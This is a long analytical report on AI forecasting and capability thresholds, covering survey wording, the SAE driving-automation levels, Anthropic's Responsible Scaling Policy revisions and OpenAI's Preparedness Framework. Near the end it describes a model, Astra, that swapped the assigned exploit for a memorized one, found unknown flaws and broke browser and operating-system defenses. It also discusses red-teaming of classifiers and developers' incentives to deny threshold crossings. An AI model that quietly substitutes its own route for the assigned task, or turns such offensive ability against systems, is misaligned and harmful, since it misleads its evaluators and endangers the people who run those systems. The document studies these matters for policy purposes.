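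They also cite a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues on existential risk from AI. College graduates' estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was put. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily influenced, but the 17-year difference shows that wording affects their answers too.

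The Forecasting Research Institute has given its panel questions that look more like ladders, including one in which respondents chose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to this framing. Critics of such a question worry that people who expect even less progress than the slow scenario cannot say so, and that their answers therefore make the slow scenario look more demanding or more likely than it is. But the same survey had other questions that allowed very low answers. If the three scenarios had badly distorted people's views, those answers should contradict their choice of scenario.

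The institute also uses the writer Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale" to rate AI's effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Averaging the levels means treating them as equally spaced. The institute also reports the chance of each level, such as 35 percent for Level 8, which doesn't require that assumption.

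None of these studies compared the accuracy of forecasters who used a ladder with the accuracy of those who did not. Researchers could randomly give some people a ladder, others a cognitive profile, and others a plain description of the event. To make their accuracy comparable, everyone would have to forecast the same results, such as scores on a dozen tests a year later. Until someone does this, the evidence that ladders make forecasts worse is indirect. The AI Impacts results show that the way a question is asked can easily change the dates people give, but those questions contained no ladder.

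Forecasters have made errors like those in Todd's review when answering the institute's plainly worded questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33 percent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one version of the set soon after the survey closed.

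There is also some evidence that people's beliefs about when the last level will arrive have little effect on how accurately they forecast AI progress over a single year. When Epoch AI scored predictions for 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

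## What happened to forecasts based on the levels of driving automation

Few forecasts of general AI have had time to come true or fail, but many forecasts of self-driving cars have. The driving forecasts are a useful comparison because Morris and colleagues modelled Levels of AGI on the levels of driving automation, and companies have been announcing dates for self-driving cars for more than a decade.

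### Who drives at each level

The driving levels come from J3016, a standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, first published in January 2014. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which DeepMind's researchers cite, sorts driving systems by how they divide the work between a person and a machine.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something goes wrong | Where it works |
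|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | person | person | person | not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | person and system (one task each) | person | person | limited conditions |
| 2: Partial | system | person | person | limited conditions |
| 3: Conditional | system | system | person | limited conditions |
| 4: High | system | system | system | limited conditions |
| 5: Full | system | system | system | wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

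At Level 2 the driver still has to watch the road. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. If a Level 4 freeway system reaches the end of the freeway while the person in the driver's seat is asleep, it has to bring the car to safety by itself.

Levels 4 and 5 divide the driving work in the same way and differ only in where the system can drive. A Level 4 system may work only on certain streets, at certain speeds or in good weather. SAE International acknowledges that, for simplicity, the standard combines the separate questions of who drives and where they can drive. DeepMind's grid records the corresponding properties of AI systems, performance and generality, separately.

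SAE International also warns against treating the levels as a ranking. It describes them as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are only labels, and says they do not indicate "relative merit, technology sophistication, or order of deployment". For example, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs much better technology.

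This goes a little too far, since the levels do have one kind of order. The machine's share of the work never shrinks from one level to the next, and the same document describes SAE's distinctions as allowing a "step-wise progression through the levels". But this orders the levels by responsibility, and a forecaster needs them ordered by difficulty to predict which will arrive first.

### Predictions and results

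In December 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Fortune (2015) that the company would have complete autonomy in about two years. He expected regulators to take another year to approve it, and five or more in some places. In July 2020 he said Tesla was very close to Level 5 and would have its "basic functionality" that year, a goal he first stated in 2019, according to BusinessLIVE's *Tesla ‘very close’ to developing driverless cars, says Elon Musk* (2020). Carmakers also announced dates for Levels 3 and 4.

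| Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2015 | complete autonomy in about two years | not reached by the end of 2017 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Level 4 cars in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | its self-driving venture closed in 2022 without a public driverless service |
| Audi, July 2017 | the new A8 would be the first Level 3 car on sale | Audi dropped the feature in 2020 |
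| Musk, July 2020 | basic functionality of Level 5 by the end of the year | Tesla's cars still needed a driver's supervision |

In both 2015 and 2020, Musk forecast a car that needs no driver, but the level numbers he used make it look as if he raised his target. In 2015 he called complete autonomy "level 4", which is Level 5 on SAE's scale. Engineers had not yet settled on one scale, and the German scale that SAE had adapted had no Level 5.

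The phrase "basic functionality" is also a problem. J3016 does not allow fractional levels, so it offers no way to decide whether a car has the basic functionality of Level 5. Musk could have claimed success with a car that drove itself most of the time, and nobody could have used the standard to prove him wrong.

The first products also arrived out of numerical order. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless (Level 4) taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Five months later, in Japan, Honda introduced the first Level 3 car that customers could lease.

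### Driverless taxis in 2026

Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) still describes the technology as Level 4. The company relies partly on detailed maps, which help it check that the system is ready before it carries its first passengers in a new place.

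In November 2025 Waymo began offering freeway trips in California. It paused freeway rides across the country in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and gradually resumed them from late July. On November 5 three more cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and the company again stopped freeway rides everywhere. It continued to offer rides on ordinary streets in its 15 metropolitan areas.

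Waymo's service was at Level 4 before it drove on freeways, while it did, and after it stopped. A forecaster who asked only when Level 4 would arrive could defend answering "several decades ago", because of the airport shuttles, or "2020", because of Phoenix. To get a useful answer, the forecaster would have to specify which roads the service must cover and how long it must last.

The ban is compatible with a good safety record. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries over more than 270 million miles than comparable human drivers would have had. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. These figures are averages over all kinds of driving, whereas California objected to how the cars behaved around road works and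 emergency vehicles. So even a system that does only one job can have a jagged profile, with good average performance but poor performance in some situations.

The level of automation is also of little use for predicting the effects of driverless taxis. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. That figure is more useful than the level for predicting a city's traffic.

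### The people behind the machine

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, complain that the levels hide how the two share a task. Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab told Sataua that Waymo's service "is not autonomous driving", because remote staff help when a car runs into problems. J3016 allows a Level 4 car to have remote assistants, but a car that sometimes depends on a remote person to take over when the system fails is only Level 3. The level does not show how many assistants a company employs or how often its cars need them, and anyone predicting how driverless taxis will affect employment needs both numbers.

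The levels also describe what designers expect people to do, which may differ from what people actually do. Under the standard, the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car counts as the backup even when asleep. That is reasonable for classifying designs, but people forecasting crashes should not assume that the backup is awake.

Before J3016 existed, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US military abandon "levels of autonomy" for drones and other unmanned systems. The report came from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense. The board thought that these schemes made designers concentrate on the computer and neglect how it works with its operator. It also said that a machine doesn't have a single level throughout a mission. For example, a drone that flies a planned route by itself while a person decides where to point its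 camera would be at a high level and a low level at the same time.

The board complained that people had treated the levels as a roadmap for development, which is its criticism most relevant to forecasting. It believed this had produced machines that could perform particular functions but were not resilient overall. Elsewhere it blames brittle designs for higher staffing and training costs, and links new kinds of failure in more autonomous systems to deaths from friendly fire. It does not compare teams that used levels with teams that didn't, so its evidence of harm is expert testimony rather than measurement.

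The board wanted designers to stop using levels and instead state which decisions the computer makes and which a person makes, in each phase of a mission and at each rank of command. J3016 partly does this. It defines each level by the person's role as well as the machine's, and it applies the level to the feature in use rather than the whole car. One car might offer cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam system at Level 3 and automatic parking at Level 4.

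### What the levels did for the law

Defenders of the levels can reply that lawmakers needed them. SAE based J3016 largely on a German study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation. A legislature that wants to ban texting at the wheel has to know whether the person in the front seat is the driver, as at Level 2, or a passenger, as at Level 4. After a crash, the same distinction helps a court ask whether a driver neglected the road or the system failed at its own task. SAE International describes the levels as technical rather than legal, so they don't settle who is liable, but they define clear roles to which the law can attach duties.

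In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation told manufacturers to classify their systems by SAE's definitions of the automation levels, and regulators said they would tell a company if they disagreed with its choice, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. SAE's own account of the first ten years, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), says the standard gave engineers a common vocabulary and that later versions covered the human roles more fully. SAE is not a neutral judge of its own standard, but the government's decision to use it is good evidence that the vocabulary met a need.

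This defense does not require the levels to arrive in order. A legislature can define the duties of a Level 3 driver even if nobody ever sells a Level 3 car. The levels could therefore be useful for writing laws even if they are a poor guide to when each level will arrive.

### Ladder errors and ordinary optimism

The numbering can lead to some mistakes. Someone who expected companies to climb one level at a time would have wrongly expected Level 3 cars to arrive before driverless taxis. A carmaker sells to people who drive in all sorts of places, so it tends to add features to a car that still has a driver. A taxi company can start with driverless cars in a few well-mapped neighborhoods and then expand. Neither company has to go through the other's stages.

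The numbering also makes Level 5 look like one more step after Level 4, even though it requires going from driving in some places to driving everywhere. Six years after Waymo opened in Phoenix, its cars still did not reliably recognize closed lanes.

It is harder to show that either mistake caused the failed predictions, because they could have been made and missed even if nobody had numbered the levels. Ford planned to skip Level 3 and missed its date anyway. In 2015, Musk expected complete autonomy within two years, and in 2020 his reason was that "there are no fundamental challenges", which is a belief about the technology, not the levels. CarAdvice's *Musk* (2020) reports that by then most other carmakers were quietly pushing back their deadlines because their systems kept making mistakes in real-life situations.

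The crash figures suggest a simpler reason for the optimism. At 4.06 crashes per million miles, a human driver has about a 99.6 percent chance of covering 1,000 miles without a crash. A system that crashed ten times as often would still have a 96 percent chance. It would be far too dangerous to use without a driver, but an engineer who watched it cover 1,000 miles without a crash might reasonably think the problem was nearly solved.

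### Where the comparison with general AI fails

J3016 classifies a driving system by what its manufacturer designed it to do, while DeepMind's performance levels rate a system on how well it performs, whatever its makers intended. Under J3016, a Level 4 car that drives badly is still Level 4. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify the choice.

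The levels of driving automation more closely match DeepMind's separate table of autonomy, because both describe how people and machines divide the work. Driverless taxis and the agents of 2026 both came earlier than someone reading the levels literally would have expected.

Mistakes also do more harm on the road. A taxi has to drive safely almost all the time before its owner can remove the driver, while a coding agent that fails one time in three may still be useful, because a programmer can discard its bad work. The long wait between an impressive test drive and a working taxi service may therefore have no equivalent in software, though it probably has one in surgery. Waymo also has to bring cars and maps to each new city, whereas a developer can release a new language model to millions of people in a day.

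The carmakers in the table overestimated progress in self-driving, whereas nearly every group in Todd's review of recent AI forecasts underestimated progress in AI. Anyone who responded to the delays in self-driving cars by pushing back their AI dates in early 2025 would probably have made their forecasts worse.

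## Can a developer tell when a threshold has been crossed? Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Under J3016, a carmaker assigns its own system's level and doesn't have to show how well the system drives. An AI company that promises stronger safeguards once its models reach a certain ability has a harder task, because it has to find out whether they have. Anthropic has been trying to do this since September 2023. It has published every version of its policy, with reasons for most of the changes, so outsiders can follow in unusual detail what happened when a company had to base decisions on a capability ladder.

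### Levels modelled on biosafety

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous ones. Anthropic adapted the idea in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the language models of the day, and ASL-3 was for models that would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely. Anthropic describes the principle as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a certain capability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause.

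Anthropic had to write levels for models nobody had built, whereas biologists assign levels to microbes that already exist and whose effects on people doctors have usually seen. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in considerable detail, left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and promised to define each new level before its models reached it. In making that promise, Anthropic assumed it would notice its models approaching a level early enough to write rules for it.

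Anthropic also had to avoid passing a threshold between rounds of tests. Its 2023 policy therefore called for a buffer, meaning that the tests had to trigger a warning while reaching the threshold would still take a sixfold increase in effective compute. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a sixfold buffer gives about ten months' warning, or about five if progress were twice as fast.

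The buffer was measured in compute but the thresholds were defined by abilities, so to use the buffer Anthropic had to predict what a model could do with six times the effective compute. In October 2024 it admitted that it could not do so with confidence. In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this was acceptable while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Version 2.0 of the policy, published at the same time, dropped the fixed buffer.

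Any developer that wants safeguards ready before a dangerous ability appears has to predict when that ability will appear, whether or not its policy uses numbered levels. But the figure of six made it look as if Anthropic knew how far away the next level was, when it knew only the order of the levels.

The same review found that one round of tests was three days late and, more seriously, that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Without these techniques, a model looks further from a threshold than it is. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was low, and began to track such gaps.

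### From levels of models to levels of safeguards

In version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped using "AI Safety Level" for tiers of models and kept the term only for safeguards. Separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed those safeguards.

This was a sensible fix, but it changed the meaning of any forecast about ASL-3. Suppose someone had predicted in early 2024 that Anthropic would have an ASL-3 model by mid-2025. That forecast was originally about what a model could do. Under the new definition, Anthropic could make it come true by applying ASL-3 safeguards to a model that might not need them, which is roughly what it did.

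In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance. It explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to helping with a weapon but far from automating research, so there was no single fourth level to define. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons.

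This change is a clear concession to critics of capability ladders. Anthropic had a practical reason to want discrete levels, but after working with them for a year and a half, it found that the abilities it cared about did not appear together. It made the change eleven months before the 2026 rewrite and did not cite competition or politics as the reason.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, though it had not determined that it had. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that check users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also controlled who could get exemptions, paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and tightened security to make the model harder to steal.

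May 2025 is therefore the date when one company stopped being sure that its model lacked a certain ability in biology, not the date when AI reached that ability. What ASL-3 required was also still changing. Earlier that month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

The label also doesn't show whether the safeguards work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then raised its past assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, but still rated the risk low.

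### The zone of ambiguity

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic explained that it had found capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether they had passed them. It called this the "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic's main example was biology, where its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. While a model fails such tests, its developer has a good argument that the risk is low, because someone who can't get correct answers from the model will not get far with its help. Once the model passes, the developer loses that argument but does not gain a good argument that the risk is high. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and a written test does not measure how much the model helps with those.

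The obvious next step is to test whether a model helps people with laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this, but the results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish, so the results only show what an older model could do.

Even if a developer's models improve quickly, there can be a long period when tests can neither confirm nor rule out that they have crossed a threshold. The uncertainty in METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon, for example, was equal to about 14 months of progress. If a policy defined its threshold as a time horizon, the best models would spend about that long in the uncertain range. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, so it would have to write at least two, and possibly four, without a clear answer.

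A cautious company can add safeguards as soon as it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. This works if the safeguards are affordable, as Anthropic says ASL-3's were. It works less well at higher levels, where adequate safeguards may not exist. RAND says its strictest standard for protecting a model from theft, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" to meet. Without adequate safeguards, caution could require a company to halt its business, which it will be less willing to do than add a classifier.

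Ambiguity also undermined one of the policy's larger aims. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be an important moment for the whole industry, and that it could use its evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Its case was weak because Anthropic itself was unsure whether a threshold had been crossed.

### From listed controls to arguments

Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer matches each threshold with a numbered package of controls. It recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make "a strong argument" that the model will not make a particular catastrophe significantly more likely. For the simpler chemical and biological weapons, the argument has to cover individuals and small teams who might misuse the model or steal it. Anthropic expects this argument to require much the same measures as before, including restrictions that are hard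 to evade.

An argument can take account of evidence that a fixed list would miss. For example, if a model knows a lot of biology but classifiers reliably stop people from using that knowledge, a developer can say so and show the results. But arguments are harder to check. An inspector can find out whether a company has installed a classifier, while two competent inspectors may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic accepts in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that developers will differ greatly in what they consider a good assessment, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

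The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the industry. Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, publishing risk reports, and pursuing a list of public safety goals. It describes the most demanding measures as recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic has since amended the policy four times. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, the power to request an outside review of a risk report. Version 3.3, in May, reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current in early November.

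### Rewriting the AI research threshold

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed the most. This threshold matters to forecasters because several expect general AI to follow soon after AI research is largely automated.

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, or dramatically accelerating progress |
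| 2.1, March 2025 | two separate thresholds: AI R&D-4 for the entry-level researcher, AI R&D-5 for dramatic acceleration |
| 3.0, February 2026 | compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | the same, with "progress" now meaning the models' overall capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress for reasons that plausibly include automation |

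On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, but said that ruling it out required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold in Version 3.0 and kept only the higher one, as Williams and Freund point out in their assessment for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have obliged Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with goals of their own. Anthropic no longer promises to write one, although its risk reports may include some of the same information.

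So a forecaster who predicted in 2025 that Anthropic would cross its next AI research threshold in 2026 was predicting the automation of a junior researcher's job, but would have had to resolve the forecast against a much harder test. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change. It had already started publishing reports on sabotage risk for its strongest new models, whether or not they had crossed the threshold, which made the lower threshold less important. But someone who tracked only whether "the AI research threshold" had been crossed would have thought progress was slower than it was.

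### What doubled progress means

Version 3.0 did not specify what AI had to double. In April Anthropic called its answer a clarification, but the two readings differ greatly, as the example in version 3.4 shows. In a normal year, a developer might use three times as much computing power as the year before and find algorithms that are three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 9 (3 × 3). To double the rate of progress, the developer has to make two such years' progress in one, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

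If computing power still only triples, the algorithms must become 27 times as efficient instead of 3 times, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one year. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so making them faster does not speed up discovery by the same amount. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for simplicity that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally. The pace of discovery then rises with the square root of labor, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labor.

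If AI only doubled researchers' productivity, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. The February sentence could mean that AI has to make researchers twice as productive, or about nine times as productive. Forecasters could easily have dated the threshold a year or more apart depending on which reading they chose.

Cotra thinks the true requirement is now higher still, perhaps tenfold, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Staff at Anthropic informally report a twelvefold gain. The 2025 trial of programmers showed that people can badly misjudge such gains, so the agreement between the two numbers is not very reassuring.

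Version 3.4 includes further conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, and must compare the new rate with two baselines. One is the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and the other is the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the increase. Further acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues. These conditions are a great improvement on "dramatic acceleration" because they specify what to measure and what to compare it with, but they also require several more judgments on which honest people could disagree.

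### November 2026

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The unredacted version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the numbers in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

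Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The difference wouldn't matter to a forecaster, but it determines whether progress has reached a policy's threshold of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

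METR's separate October study of Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to move its dates, did not settle the matter. Its main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. If we loosely treat the main interval as a range of probabilities, the chance that the true figure was above 2 was about even.

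Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read it on November 6 and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Three days later, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its preparations to sell shares to the public. It said it based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

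Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that these statements can both be true because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Zinner also explains that the policy allows expectations to count because test scores show a faster trend only after researchers have done the work that produced it, so a company that waits for the scores will decide too late. Anthropic warned in its October filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and added in its November filing that this had happened before.

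Counting expectations is reasonable for a warning system, but it makes a crossing depend on Anthropic's own forecast. Someone who correctly predicted that Anthropic would cross the threshold in 2026 was therefore predicting that the company would make such a forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. It also had METR redact evidence that included forecasts of how future models will score, so outsiders can't check the basis for the determination.

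It is also unclear what crossing the threshold triggers. Under version 3.4, an outside reviewer must examine a heavily redacted risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. But Anthropic has declared the threshold met without saying that any particular model meets it, so on a literal reading, the duty to get an outside review may not have begun. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications. METR has already reviewed two of Anthropic's reports voluntarily. METR (2026) published the first review in May and expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report as a result.

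### A reason not to declare a crossing

Under the old policy, a developer that declared a threshold crossed might have to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic said it rewrote the policy partly because this created an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, which could mislead the public about the risk.

The incentive to deny that a model has crossed a threshold is most harmful when the evidence is mixed, because nobody has to lie. Each researcher only has to find the reassuring evidence a little more convincing than the rest, or ask for one more study. To deny a clear crossing, the developer would have to lie, and some of its staff would know. Developers will therefore tend to recognize a crossing too late when it is both expensive and hard to measure, and forecasters who rely on those developers' declarations will tend to date abilities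 too late.

Anthropic's record is some evidence against this, since it activated ASL-3 safeguards and declared the AI research threshold met when it could have defended waiting. But by November 2026 a declaration had much milder consequences than it would have had under the old policy, because it no longer risked triggering a pause. The filing also created its own incentives, since a company that sells shares can get into legal trouble for leaving out an important risk, and some investors may be glad to hear that its research is speeding up. The timing fits the view that companies are more candid when the consequences are milder, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the evidence had become stronger.

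Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They thought this made it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They became more positive on closer reading. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that the commitment had always contained an escape clause. The first version of the policy allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second let Anthropic use weaker safeguards whenever a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones.

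They conclude that being honest about such limits is better than leaving in place a promise the company won't keep, and they value the new reports and public goals. Their remaining objection is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that outside review is compulsory only under very narrow conditions.

### Did the levels fail?

Anthropic only partly blames the levels themselves for this history. It also cites a political climate hostile to regulation and higher-level safeguards that no company could achieve alone. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

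Competition seems to explain the end of Anthropic's pause commitment better than ambiguity about whether a threshold has been crossed. Even with a perfect test for every threshold, Anthropic would have had the same reason to abandon the pause, because its competitors would still have carried on. If the tests were as poor as they are but every developer had agreed to the same rules, Anthropic could have acted early whenever it was in doubt, as it did with ASL-3, without losing ground. Ambiguity better explains why Anthropic replaced lists of controls with arguments. Bundling thresholds into levels had already failed by itself in March 2025.

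In 2023 Anthropic expected that it would be able to recognize when a model had crossed a threshold, and that others would find the evidence persuasive. It was wrong about both, and the idea of levels as steps with clear edges probably made the mistake easier to make. But the mistake was about what people would be able to observe, not how fast AI would improve. A policy with unranked thresholds would have had to rely on the same poor tests.

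The levels also achieved a good deal. Anthropic says that having to meet the ASL-3 standard made it develop increasingly accurate classifiers, which it has used ever since. Within months of the first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that had done so by early 2026. Governments in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the same ideas. Companies might have built some of this anyway, but it seems unlikely that so many would have chosen such similar frameworks without an example to copy.

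ASL-3 had two advantages over the levels above it. Anthropic had described its contents in detail, and models were about to need it. A public goal with a deadline can have the same advantages without being part of a ladder. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal that by January 1, 2027, it would be at least as good at finding ways around its own classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system to do this and met the goal on October 6, almost three months early and five weeks before it declared the AI research threshold met.

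## Thresholds set separately for each risk, and the forecasts that policies ask for

Anthropic concluded in 2025 that dangerous abilities don't emerge together. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set a separate threshold for each danger, so a model can cross the one for hacking without coming near the one for biological weapons. With separate thresholds, nobody has to decide whether the model is general, how to average its abilities, or which danger should come first. But a company may still be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, or may find out too late to prepare.

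### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in December 2023, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI says a model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one with Critical capability could open new routes. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

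The first version also had two lower levels, Low and Medium, and OpenAI had said it would not release a model above Medium. Fortune (2025) reports that under the new version OpenAI may release a High model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even a Critical one if a rival had already released something similar.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes the removal of the lower levels as a loss. It grants that they could seem pointless, since every decent model was at least Medium and everyone agreed that Medium models could be released, but argues that they helped people think about danger on a scale from 0.0 to 4.0. The decimals are misleading because they imply distances between the levels that nobody has defined.

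The complaint still has some force, because "below High" now covers everything from a harmless model to one that is almost High. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is rated below High in self-improvement, yet it solved 78 percent of a set of debugging problems that had taken the company's own researchers hours or days. Someone who saw only the rating could not tell Astra from a model that solved none of them.

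### How OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that after a few days of tests the company could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed the rating, and the company released the model two days later.

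OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, but some of the flaws were probably in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

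OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra a goal, some source code and standard tools, but did not guide its research. After 29 hours it had taken control of a browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It also broke the defenses of an operating system within 12 hours.

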